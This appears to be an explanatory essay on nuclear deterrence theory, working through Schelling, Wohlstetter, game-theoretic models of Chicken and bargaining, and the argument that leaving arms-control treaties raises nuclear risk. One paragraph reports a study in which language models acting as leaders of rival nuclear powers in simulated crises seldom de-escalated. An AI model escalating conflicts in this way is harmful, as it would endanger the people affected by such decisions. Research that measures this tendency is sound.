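# Rationality and Information in Nuclear Deterrence: What Happens When States Know Less About Each Other

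## Nuclear deterrence and the argument about information

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the other side expect to lose more from nuclear retaliation than it would gain by attacking. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it during the Cold War, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. The usual explanation of why it works is that governments weigh these gains and losses and decide not to attack. But they can only weigh what they know, or think they know, about the other side. Many arms-control treaties supply some of that knowledge by letting rivals inspect, count or photograph each other's forces. People who disagree about leaving such a treaty are therefore partly disagreeing about how deterrence works.

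### Punishment and the need to survive

A threat can deter by denial or by punishment. Denial means convincing an attacker that the attack will fail, or will succeed only with unacceptable losses; good air defences might do this. Punishment means threatening terrible damage afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeds. Nuclear Policy 101's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a teaching lecture, credits the distinction to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Nuclear deterrence has mostly relied on punishment, since nobody has found a dependable defence against a large nuclear attack.

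In 1945 it was unclear whether the atomic bomb would deter anyone. Many of the scientists who had built it believed that whoever struck first would win, and people often compared two nuclear rivals to a pair of machine gunners in a small room. Bernard Brodie, then an analyst at Yale, agreed with the scientists that cities would be the main targets and that no defence would work, but he rejected their conclusion. He wrote in 1946 that an aggressor who must expect retaliation would suffer far worse destruction than Germany just had, even in victory, and that no victory would be worth that. He concluded that American security policy must first guarantee that the country could hit back. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, had reached much the same view in 1940. They argued that shelters would be useless on a large scale and that the best reply to a German bomb would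 be a counter-threat with a similar one.

Brodie's guarantee is harder to provide than it sounds, as the United States had already learned with conventional forces. In 1940 and 1941 it sent B-17 bombers to Clark Field in the Philippines and moved most of its West Coast battle fleet to Pearl Harbor, hoping to deter Japan. According to Nuclear Policy 101, these forces instead became the best reason for Japan to attack. Crews parked the bombers wing tip to wing tip to keep the taxiways clear for a quick departure, and Japan wrecked them on the ground. It also crippled the fleet at its moorings.

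### First strikes, second strikes and counterforce

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Bombing a city without warning would be the first use of nuclear weapons but not a first strike, because the victim would still have its missiles. A first strike relies on counterforce targeting, which means aiming at weapons and command systems instead of cities. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

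Having bombs does not by itself give a state the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, disputed the then common belief that it did. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, each with its own missile, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still appeal only to a madman. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed, without saying so, that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, Wohlstetter estimated that one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

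Survival is also only one of the hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force has to

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime, without accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate, which someone must still be able to make and send;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get through the enemy's air defences;
- destroy its targets despite shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

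If a bomber had an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, and the chances were independent, it would complete its mission about one time in three. Wohlstetter therefore thought deterrence should be measured by the force left after the enemy had done all the damage it could, rather than by whether a state matched the enemy's bombers and rockets.

Survivable forces also reassure the other side. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why by describing a Wild West gunfight, in a passage The Washington Times (2005) quoted when he won the Nobel prize in economics. If both gunmen were sure to survive long enough to return fire accurately, neither would gain by drawing early or have much reason to fear that the other would. A state should therefore want its enemy's retaliatory weapons to be safe too. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*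 (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, adds that a state trying to prevent war should protect its missiles, for example in silos, in preference to its population.

A state may want counterforce weapons only to limit the damage if war comes, but a first strike would require the same weapons. Wohlstetter conceded this difficulty in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1960, where he wrote that a force able to blunt a badly planned attack might suggest an intention to strike first unless its owner also had a very strong second-strike capability. Analysts call it crisis stability when neither side has reason to strike first out of fear, even in a severe crisis.

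### The vocabulary of games

Schelling's gunmen are playing a game in the technical sense. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of kicking a rock down a hill, for which you need to think only about the rock and the slope. If you kick a person instead, you have to think about what they expect you to do and what they will do about it.

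The *players* are those who make the choices, such as the two governments in a border dispute. A *payoff* is a number that represents how a player ranks an outcome. When payoffs only rank outcomes, only their order matters, so a government that prefers winning to compromise and compromise to war could have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, or 7,000, 12 and minus a million.

The game that deterrence theorists have used most is *Chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the Academy's version, two countries dispute a patch of territory and each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to mobilise its army. If one mobilises and the other refrains, it takes the territory. If both refrain, they will probably negotiate a division. If both mobilise, they will probably fight. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, ranks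 the outcomes of Chicken from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with country A's payoff first in each pair:

| | B refrains | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A mobilises** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chicken has two in which nobody randomises, and in each of them exactly one country mobilises. Take the top right cell. A would do worse by mobilising too (1 instead of 2), and B would do worse by standing down (3 instead of 4), so both stay where they are. The peaceful cell at top left is not an equilibrium, since either country could grab a 4 by mobilising while the other held back. Neither is war. In Chicken, as Zagare points out, rational players reach the worst outcome only by miscalculating. (Why anyone should believe a threat to bring about the outcome that both sides like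 least is the problem of credibility.)

Miscalculation comes in through *belief*, meaning the probability a player assigns to something it does not know. Treat the numbers in the table as amounts for a moment, instead of mere ranks, and let $p$ be the probability that A assigns to B's mobilising. Then A's expected payoffs are

$$\text{mobilise: } 1p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p \qquad\qquad \text{refrain: } 2p + 3(1-p) = 3 - p$$

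and they are equal when $p$ is one half. If A thinks B is less likely than that to mobilise, A should mobilise; if more likely, A should refrain. Now suppose that each government puts the chance at 40 per cent. Both mobilise, and both get the war they ranked last. Each chose correctly given what it believed, which is all that *instrumental rationality* asks of a player.

The same arithmetic gives a third equilibrium, in which each country mobilises with probability one half, so both mobilise one time in four. The Academy shows that, for plausible values, improving the loser's payoff lowers the risk of war. Raising that payoff here from 2 to 2.5 reduces the chance that both mobilise from 25 to 16 per cent.

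People can also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Two generals may both want peace, and each may be content to prepare for it as long as he thinks the other is doing the same. If one begins to suspect the other of preparing for war, preparing for peace may no longer be his best choice.

Game theory distinguishes complete information from perfect information. Under *complete information*, every player knows every player's options and payoffs, and knows that the others know them. Under *perfect information*, every player sees all earlier moves before choosing. Chess has both. The Chicken game above has complete but not perfect information, because both governments know all the payoffs in the table but each must choose without seeing the other's move. A game can also have perfect but not complete information. For example, a government may see every tank arrive at the border without knowing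 whether its rival would rather fight than back down.

That last kind of fact is *private information*, which one player has about itself and the other lacks. Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), a plain-language companion to the Academy's paper, gives the military strength of another country as an example. Another is resolve, the losses or risk a state will accept to prevail. Game theorists can handle uncertainty about strength and resolve together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the economist John Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game can be reduced to uncertainty about payoffs. On that approach, a state's uncertainty about how many missiles its rival has hidden is treated as uncertainty about how much damage a war would do.

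### The argument

In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn objected at once. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on U.S. Withdrawal*, they warned that the decision would erode the ability of the United States and its allies to monitor Russian forces. They said it would also worsen a relationship that already risked escalation, miscalculation and, at worst, "a catastrophic conflict".

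1. Deterrence works through rational calculation. A state refrains from attacking because it expects to lose more than it would gain.
2. The calculation needs information about the other side, such as what forces it has and what it is doing with them.
3. Leaving arms-control agreements removes such information.
4. Less information makes two things likelier: miscalculation, and pre-emption, which is striking first because one expects to be struck.

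Therefore, withdrawals from arms-control agreements raise the risk of nuclear war.

This argument is tighter than the one Moniz and Nunn wrote. They assert the loss of information, assume the account of deterrence, and attribute the danger as much to worsening relations as to missing photographs. The Fulcrum, looking back on the treaty's collapse, comes closer to the fourth step when it describes the belief behind Open Skies that enemies who can watch each other have less to fear and are less likely to blunder into war. Arbatov (2019) argues more broadly in *Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence can support international security only in combination with negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. The argument also applies beyond Open Skies. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces and gave each side inspection rights, expired on 5 February 2026 (GIS Reports, *Nuclear deterrence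 after arms control collapse*).

Each of these premises is disputed. An essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, questions whether leaders under the stress of a crisis calculate in the way deterrence theory assumes. Quackenbush (2010), in *Deterrence theory*, describes a school that accepts the calculation but thinks it needs very little information. For this school, whose best-known member is Kenneth Waltz, the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter. Good Authority's *The U.S. plans to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty* reports that the treaty did not significantly improve America's own intelligence, although most arms-control experts still thought leaving would do more harm than staying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws from Schelling the advice that a country should keep its adversary guessing about how it would respond to aggression, which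 is hard to reconcile with the idea that uncertainty is always dangerous.

The conclusion also has critics. The Daily Signal's *What US Leaving Open Skies Treaty Means for US-Russia Relations* grants that agreements like Open Skies can be stabilising when all parties comply, but argues that Russia had not complied and that leaving could strengthen the US position in later negotiations.

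## What deterrence requires of a rational actor

The argument about treaties starts from the claim that deterrence works through rational calculation. "Rational" has a much less demanding meaning in game theory than in everyday use. A common objection to the claim is that leaders are not rational, since they lose their tempers, believe strange things and sometimes start wars that ruin them. Whether this behavior undermines the claim depends on which meaning is used.

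### Rational in what sense?

A player is instrumentally rational if it chooses the action that best serves its goals given its beliefs. *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now* (Zagare 2013) contrasts this with what the economist Herbert Simon called procedural rationality, which requires a nearly all-knowing decision-maker who coolly weighs every course of action. An instrumentally rational leader only has to act for a reason, even if the goals are wrong-headed or emotional, the beliefs are false, or the result is a disaster.

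A president who trusts a false intelligence report and acts sensibly on it is rational but badly informed. A gambler can also be rational, because the payoffs already include a taste for risk, and so can a dictator who would trade a million citizens for a province. Even sanity is not strictly necessary. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) relays a secondhand report that patients in mental hospitals often cultivate a carelessness about injury that makes them hard to threaten and good at coercing others.

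Deterrence also does not require leaders to calculate expected payoffs. In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) say they disagree with each other about whether statesmen do anything like this, but they think the theory holds either way, as long as leaders behave as if they did.

People can still fall short of this modest standard in different ways. Schelling lists inconsistent values, faulty calculation, failure to receive or send messages, random influences on a decision, and the confusion that results when people with different aims have to act as a group. He remarks that Hitler, the French Parliament, the commander of a bomber and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor may all have been irrational, but not in the same way. These failings probably don't all have the same effect on deterrence.

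### The condition for deterrence

Suppose a government is considering a nuclear attack. If it does nothing, it keeps the status quo, which we can value at 0. If it attacks and the victim does not retaliate, it gains $G$. If the victim does retaliate, the attacker ends up with a loss of $L$, after subtracting anything the attack won. Let $r$ be the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. The expected payoff from attacking is

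$$(1-r)G - rL$$

and the threat of retaliation deters if this is less than 0. Rearranging gives

$$r > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Achen and Snidal state the same condition in words: the initiator must expect less from attacking than from continuing the status quo. They stress that all the quantities are subjective, so deterrence depends on the initiator's own estimate of the chance of retaliation, even if the victim knows that estimate is wrong.

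Now let $G$ be 1 and $L$ be 99, so that the attacker would lose ninety-nine times as much from retaliation as it hoped to win. The threshold is 1/100. An attacker that puts the probability of retaliation at exactly 1 per cent is indifferent, and any higher probability deters it. At 2 per cent the expected payoff is $0.98 - 1.98 = -1$, so the attacker expects to lose as much as it had hoped to gain.

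A leader can greatly underestimate the chance of retaliation and still be deterred. If the true chance is 90 per cent and a leader puts it at 5 per cent, the leader still does not attack, because only a belief below 1 per cent would change the decision. This arithmetic underlies Waltz's view that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter. In a conventional border war where $G$ and $L$ are both 1, by contrast, the threshold is 50 per cent, so a leader who puts the chance at 45 per cent when it is 55 per cent will attack by mistake.

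But the room for error can shrink, partly because $r$ is the product of two chances, that the victim's weapons survive and get through and that somebody orders their use. Suppose an attacker estimates these at one in three and one in twenty. Then $r$ is about 1.7 per cent, and the threat deters the attack. If the attacker finds a way to destroy more of the weapons on the ground, and the first chance falls to one in ten, $r$ drops to 0.5 per cent and the attacker expects to gain by attacking.

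The other weak point is the zero. A government that expects things to go badly if it waits does not value the status quo at 0. Write $s$ for what it expects from doing nothing, and the condition becomes

$$r > \frac{G-s}{G+L}$$

When $s$ is −50, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 51 per cent. The leader then attacks unless retaliation looks more likely than not, so a modest error in estimating that likelihood can decide whether the attack happens. In this calculation, how satisfied a state is with the status quo can matter more than the size of the arsenal. Zagare complains that most deterrence theorists have ignored this satisfaction.

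### Why would a rational victim retaliate?

Even a threshold of 1 per cent will not be met if the attacker is certain that the victim will hold back. Suppose an attack has left the victim's cities in ruins, but its submarines are still at sea. Firing their missiles would save nobody, would kill millions of people, and might provoke another attack. Amadae (2015) explains in *Deterrence* that the threat amounts to promising an action that will no longer serve any of the retaliator's purposes when the time comes. A rational victim would therefore not retaliate, and an attacker who knows this can set $r$ at 0 and attack.

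Early deterrence theorists saw the difficulty. Brodie wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect the United States to be "vindictive and irrational" if attacked. Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, cites this remark to support his charge that classical deterrence theorists assume the same governments are rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. A theorist can derive almost anything from inconsistent assumptions. Some have used the theory to argue that an Iranian bomb would stabilise the Middle East, while others who start from the same assumptions oppose letting Iran have one. The political scientist Christopher Achen, who defended the theory with Snidal two years later, wrote in 1987 that deterrence theorists have to assume "that nations are not always self-interestedly rational".

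Jimmy Carter also faced this problem as president. According to Amadae, his moral scruples were so evident that nobody could believe he would preside over massive retaliation. He took office hoping to reduce the arsenals, but in 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, which committed the United States to preparing to fight and prevail in a prolonged nuclear war. A threat to fight such a war may be easier to believe than a threat to retaliate, because a leader who would never kill millions for revenge might still use nuclear weapons to win. Amadae attributes Carter's change of course to the way strategists framed the problem, and rejects Brian Auten's view that Carter's team simply came to understand the strategic facts. Whichever explanation is right, a force built to win needs counterforce weapons, which are bad for crisis stability.

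Brodie's phrase conflates two different things. A vindictive leader who takes revenge is instrumentally rational, because revenge is that leader's goal. The contradiction appears only if the victim cares about nothing except what it can still save and the attacker knows this, as it would under complete information. If $G$ is 1 and $L$ is 99, a slightly more than one in a hundred chance that the victim is vindictive is enough to restore deterrence. A little uncertainty therefore helps keep the peace in this case, although private information can also cause wars.

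### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's best-known answer was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. Suppose two people are in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other will not believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat, the other has reason to row. Brinkmanship works by raising a shared risk in this way, one that neither side fully controls. Schelling pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom, and a person on it may fall despite trying hard not to.

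The advantage of threatening a risk of catastrophe is that the government making the threat never has to choose catastrophe. A government would be foolish to accept a certain loss of 99 to protect something worth 3, but it might rationally accept a 2 per cent chance of that loss, because the expected loss is 1.98. Schelling thought that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky in this way. Theorists such as Robert Powell later built formal models of these contests in risk-taking.

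Rocking the boat makes sense in a crisis, while there is still something to save, but it doesn't explain why a victim whose cities have already been destroyed would retaliate. Schelling replies that governments do not fully control their own decisions. Much depends on who is in the room, what they have misunderstood and whether they panic, and an officer with delegated authority may not decide as the president would have done. An attacker can therefore hardly be 99 per cent sure that every surviving commander will see that retaliation is pointless and hold back. This seems a good answer for an attack on the scale of $L = 99$, but it is weaker for small attacks, where the threshold is higher and the victim has more left to lose. A command system loose enough to retaliate without a rational decision might also launch when there has been no attack.

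Schelling argued that uncertainty deters an enemy when a government's troops are so entangled in a place that the government itself does not know whether it could stay out of a fight. The common advice to keep the enemy guessing fails, he argued, if the enemy is guessing only about what the government will choose to do. An enemy who seizes a small piece of territory may reasonably guess that the victim would prefer not to fight over it.

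### The uses of seeming mad

Another way to make an irrational threat believable is to look irrational. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, says that a threat is normally implausible because carrying it out would be costly or irrational, and describes four remedies:

- bind yourself irrevocably to carry it out;
- put up something you will forfeit if you do not;
- make the victim unsure what would be rational for you;
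- appear irrational or, like Hitler, be irrational.

Schelling gives milder cases in which being less capable helps. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which makes sense if the aim is to keep pirates from gaining anything by threats. The secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they cannot prove how they voted.

Seeming mad is riskier than either of these. Suppose a leader's performance raises the opponent's estimate of $r$ from 2 per cent to 20. The opponent may also conclude that such a leader could attack at any moment, which lowers the value of waiting from 0 to −30. The threshold for deterrence then rises from 1 per cent to 31, so an opponent who would have refrained at 2 per cent attacks at 20. A leader who uses this tactic has to seem mad only when provoked, which is difficult to convey to a frightened enemy.

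The historical evidence is not encouraging either. Zagare cites work by Vesna Danilovic, who found that a state's interests in a region were a much better predictor than its coercive bargaining tactics of whether it could protect others there. Paul Huth found that successful deterrence was associated with firm but flexible negotiation and with matching the other side's deployments. Both studied attempts to protect third parties, so their results do not directly test threats to retaliate for an attack on a state's own cities.

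### Perfect Deterrence Theory

In a 2000 book, Zagare and Marc Kilgour tried to remove the inconsistency. Their Perfect Deterrence Theory requires players to be rational at every point where they might have to choose, including points they never reach. "Perfect" refers to this requirement, which comes from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. Chicken assumes that both players would always rather give way than fight, but Zagare and Kilgour let these preferences vary.

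They also distinguish capable threats from credible ones. A threat is *capable* if it would hurt enough that the other side prefers the status quo to conflict. It is *credible* if the side making it would rather carry it out than give way. In one of their games, Challenger first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, Defender concedes or resists. If Defender resists, Challenger backs down or holds firm, and holding firm leads to conflict. Zagare works through the following versions of the game. Payoffs run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with Challenger's listed first.

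| | Neither threat credible | Only Challenger's threat credible | Defender's threat credible but not capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Defender concedes | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Challenger backs down | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Conflict | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **Result of rational play** | Status quo | Defender concedes | Conflict |

When neither threat is credible, working backwards from the last move gives the outcome. Challenger would back down if Defender resisted, because backing down is worth 2 to it and fighting only 1. Defender knows this and would resist a demand, because resisting would then be worth 3 and conceding 2. Challenger can therefore expect only 2 from making a demand, and prefers the status quo at 3. Deterrence works even though Defender would rather concede than fight.

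If Challenger would rather fight than back down, Defender will give in, because giving in (2) is better for it than conflict (1). Challenger therefore makes its demand, even though Defender's preferences have not changed. If Challenger also prefers conflict to the status quo, as in the last column, no amount of resolve by Defender will prevent a war.

Every player in these games is rational throughout, which removes the contradiction. But Zagare and Kilgour do more to explain the crises that might lead to a nuclear attack than to explain why a state would retaliate after one. Deterrence succeeds in the first version because Challenger can back down after Defender resists. A government that has launched an all-out first strike no longer has that option. Deterring such a strike therefore requires that the victim actually want to retaliate, or that the attacker suspect it does, and this suspicion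 is again $r$.

Some of their results cast doubt on the view that nuclear deterrence is robust. When players are unsure of each other's preferences, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo, but there are usually others too, some of which allow all-out war. The same conditions can therefore produce either outcome. Zagare also argues that making war more destructive stops helping deterrence after a certain point, and can make a promise to defend an ally less credible. One possible reason follows from the inequality. Raising $L$ from 99 to 999 lowers the threshold from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but this doesn't help if it also makes the defender less willing to retaliate and $r$ falls by more than the threshold does.

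Zagare reports that tests have supported the theory. In a study of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992, Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush found that imposed settlements lasted longer than negotiated ones, as the theory predicts. Quackenbush later tested the predicted outcomes of the games directly and found them "generally supported by the empirical record". However, Zagare is judging his own theory, and most of the period covered by the settlement study was before nuclear weapons existed. The results support the general account of conflict better than they support any claim about nuclear war.

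### The dispute of 1989

In January 1989, the journal *World Politics* published a symposium on whether real leaders behave like any of these players. In *Rational Deterrence Theory*, Lebow and Stein (1989) argued that deterrence theorists generally assume a would-be attacker who is instrumentally rational, takes risks to make gains, has no domestic constraints, and knows whether it is the challenger or the defender. They concluded from their historical studies that such attackers are uncommon, and they dismissed the theories as being about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". They found that leaders sometimes calculated as the theory expects and then acted against its predictions, but that more often their calculations depended on factors the theory leaves out.

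Their cases include Japan's attack in 1941, Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's decisions before the 1973 war, and Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, which several earlier studies had attributed to a wish to avoid a loss. But a leader who attacks to avoid a loss can still be instrumentally rational. In the inequality, such a leader has a low $s$. Much of this evidence is therefore a stronger objection to the habit of setting the status quo at 0, and to picturing the attacker as a greedy opportunist, than to assuming rational calculation.

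Lebow and Stein rightly replied to this kind of defence that if a theorist can add new factors after the event until any decision looks rational, no evidence could refute the theory. A value of −50 for the status quo explains an attack only if there is some reason, apart from the attack, to think the leader rated the status quo that low.

Achen and Snidal criticized the evidence used to judge deterrence. Historians of deterrence tend to study crises, which usually begin after somebody has challenged the status quo. They seldom study the occasions when a government considered attacking and quietly dropped the idea, so their cases underrepresent deterrence's successes. Scholars also disagree about which cases to include and how to classify them. For the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan just off the Chinese coast, Achen and Snidal found one study that counted it as a success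 for deterrence, another that counted it as a failure, and a third, by Lebow, that left it out as insufficiently acute. They also acknowledged a weakness on their own side, citing Harrison Wagner's remark that "the rational theory of deterrence" does not exist, because nobody had yet worked out a fully satisfactory version of the game.

Fearon (2002) offers a way to settle the dispute. A government considers how determined the defender looks before starting a crisis. If it challenges a defender who was obviously determined, it is probably very determined itself, so threats issued after the challenge tend to fail when they are most credible. A historian who looks only at crises could conclude that credible threats do not work, even if such threats have prevented many other crises.

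That answers some of the case studies, but not all the psychological findings. People commonly take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, so a threat that makes a leader feel cornered can backfire. Lebow and Stein cite Robert Jervis on when attempts at deterrence provoke the use of force they are supposed to prevent. Lebow suggested from his study of the Falklands war that policy makers probably give too much weight to immediate and predictable harms. A politician can be quite sure of being humiliated tomorrow, whereas nuclear retaliation, though terrible, is uncertain and comes later. The psychological findings show that the values in the inequality can change during a crisis, and that the threat itself may change them in ways that weaken deterrence. They do not establish Lebow's stronger claim, in another essay, that deterrence is by nature a seriously flawed strategy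 that better theory will not repair.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that such games provide data on language models, not on human behaviour. They suspect that the models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than backing down.

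### Which failures of rationality matter

Many of the failings on Schelling's list do little harm to nuclear deterrence. A leader who is bad at probabilities can estimate the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent when it is really 60, and still hold back. A leader with contradictory views on trade or religion may still have clear views on losing the capital. A divided cabinet will not attack if every faction fears retaliation. A leader who exaggerates the danger of retaliation is usually more cautious as a result.

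Wishful certainty is much worse, because a leader who treats "very unlikely" as "impossible" has set $r$ at 0, and then no threat deters, however large $L$ is. In May 1967 Egypt's minister of war estimated that Egyptian forces could handle an intervention by the American Sixth Fleet. Lebow and Stein ask whether defenders of the theory would call this estimate a pathology outside its scope or the kind of systematic miscalculation that defeats it. Failing to hear or understand a threat has the same effect as dismissing it. If an officer launches without authority, the leader's rationality no longer matters.

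Deterrence can also fail when everyone is rational. If a ruler cares little about the population, $L$ is small when an enemy threatens only cities, so the enemy would have to threaten something the ruler values more. A leader who believes the other side is about to strike might value waiting at −50. If this leader also puts the chance of retaliation at 40 per cent, attacking first is the rational choice. A more accurate belief about the other side's intentions might change that decision, but clearer thinking would not.

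## What each side must know about the other

Deterrence requires much less than complete information. A government considering an attack is deterred if it believes the chance of retaliation is above the threshold, which may be as low as 1 per cent. It does not have to know how many missiles its rival has, where they are or what orders their crews have. Some uncertainty even helps, because it keeps an attacker from counting on the victim's restraint. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, derives the same threshold for a coalition whose members vote on whether to retaliate, and treats uncertainty about resolve as essential to deterrence.

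How much force and resolve a state has to show depends on whom it is trying to deter. Lebow and Stein (1995), in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, describe three American schools of thought. "War-fighters" believed that Soviet leaders would sacrifice their own people for world domination, so the United States had to display superior forces and obvious resolve. Supporters of mutual assured destruction thought Soviet leaders were aggressive but cautious. They thought it was enough for Moscow to know that a retaliatory strike could destroy half the Soviet population and industry, and to believe that Washington would order one. Advocates of "finite deterrence" thought that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war as much as anyone, and that a few hundred weapons and the possibility of retaliation would probably deter them. All three schools were guessing what Soviet leaders wanted, without reliable evidence.

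### Five kinds of ignorance

A state may lack information about its rival's forces, resolve, intentions or current actions, or about the condition of its own systems. Inspections and overflights help much more with some of these gaps than others.

| What a state may not know | A typical question | What inspections and overflights can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's forces | How many missiles does it have, and where? | A great deal about silos, bases and aircraft; little about submarines at sea |
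| The rival's resolve | Would it fight or give way? | Almost nothing |
| The rival's intentions | Is it planning an attack or bracing for one? | Indirect clues, such as missing preparations |
| The rival's actions at this moment | Are crews fuelling the missiles now? | Only what is visible during the visit or flight |
| The state's own systems | Is this warning real, and will our orders arrive? | Nothing directly, though they may help to check an alarm |

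Cameras are most useful for learning what forces the other side has. During the 1960 presidential election, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, better intelligence in 1961 and 1962, much of it from the first reconnaissance satellites, proved that the United States had a decisive lead. Such information also stays accurate fairly long. A silo seen in March will probably still be there in October, though information about what its crew is doing goes out of date within hours.

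Intentions and resolve are easy to confuse. A state with no plan to attack anyone may still fight to the end if it is invaded, while another may plan an invasion and call it off at the first sign of resistance. Intentions leave some physical traces, because an invasion needs ships, fuel and field hospitals, but resolve may leave none. A government may not know how much it would endure until it is tested, and it has a strong reason to exaggerate if a rival asks.

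### Why rational governments don't just tell each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the premise that war is wasteful. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. Suppose two states are dividing \$100, and either can start a war that costs each of them \$20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth \$30 to each (half of \$100, minus \$20), so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than \$30.

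More generally, scale the prize to 1, let $p$ be the probability that state A wins, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the two sides' costs. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer a peaceful settlement to war whenever A's share lies between

$$p - c_A \quad\text{and}\quad p + c_B$$

This is the *bargaining range*, and it gets wider as war takes more lives and money. Fearon assumes that the prize is divisible and that leaders do not enjoy gambling on wars, and he considers neither assumption very strong. So to explain a war between rational states, a historian has to show not only that each expected to gain from it, but also why they failed to reach a deal that both would have preferred.

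Two states might go to war because they disagree about who would win. If both are sure of victory, each thinks war is worth \$80, and no division of \$100 gives both of them that much. But Fearon argues, following Harsanyi, that two fully rational governments with the same information would agree on the odds. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not, and they could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know. They could also agree on the military odds and still go to war because one misjudges how much the other cares about the issue. Presumably it could avoid this mistake by asking.

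Governments want a good deal as well as peace, so a state may exaggerate its strength or resolve to win concessions. It may also hide its strength to keep the enemy from preparing, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. In Fearon's model, if an opponent can make any claim without penalty, the state making a demand learns nothing from those claims, because any kind of opponent would say whatever produced the smallest demand. On this account, the cause of war is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it.

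Fearon's main example is July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want to reveal how firmly Germany was backing Austria. In 1904, Russia misjudged Japan's military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them so.

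Governments can make themselves more believable by doing things a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops or staking their reputation in public. But many such actions prove resolve because they create a real risk of war, so a determined state may have to make a crisis more dangerous to be believed.

Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, complains that scholars had not carefully tested most of the recent formal work in security studies. Fearon's two cases are open to that complaint, since he chose them to illustrate the mechanism. Fearon's second explanation of war is that two states may fight even if they know everything about each other, because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain.

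### Who gains when the secret comes out

Suppose states A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 100, and war would reduce each state's payoff by 10. A wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak, so war is worth $80 - 10 = 70$ to a strong A and $50 - 10 = 40$ to a weak one. Only A knows whether it is strong. B assigns probability $q$ to A's being strong and makes a single offer, which A accepts if it is at least as good as fighting.

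| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A accepts; B keeps 60 | A fights; B expects 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 50*q* |
| 70 | A accepts; B keeps 30 | A accepts; B keeps 30 | 30 |

B prefers the low offer when $60 - 50q > 30$, that is, when $q$ is below 0.6. At $q = 0.5$, for example, B expects 35 from the low offer and 30 from the safe one, so it rationally makes the low offer despite an even chance of war.

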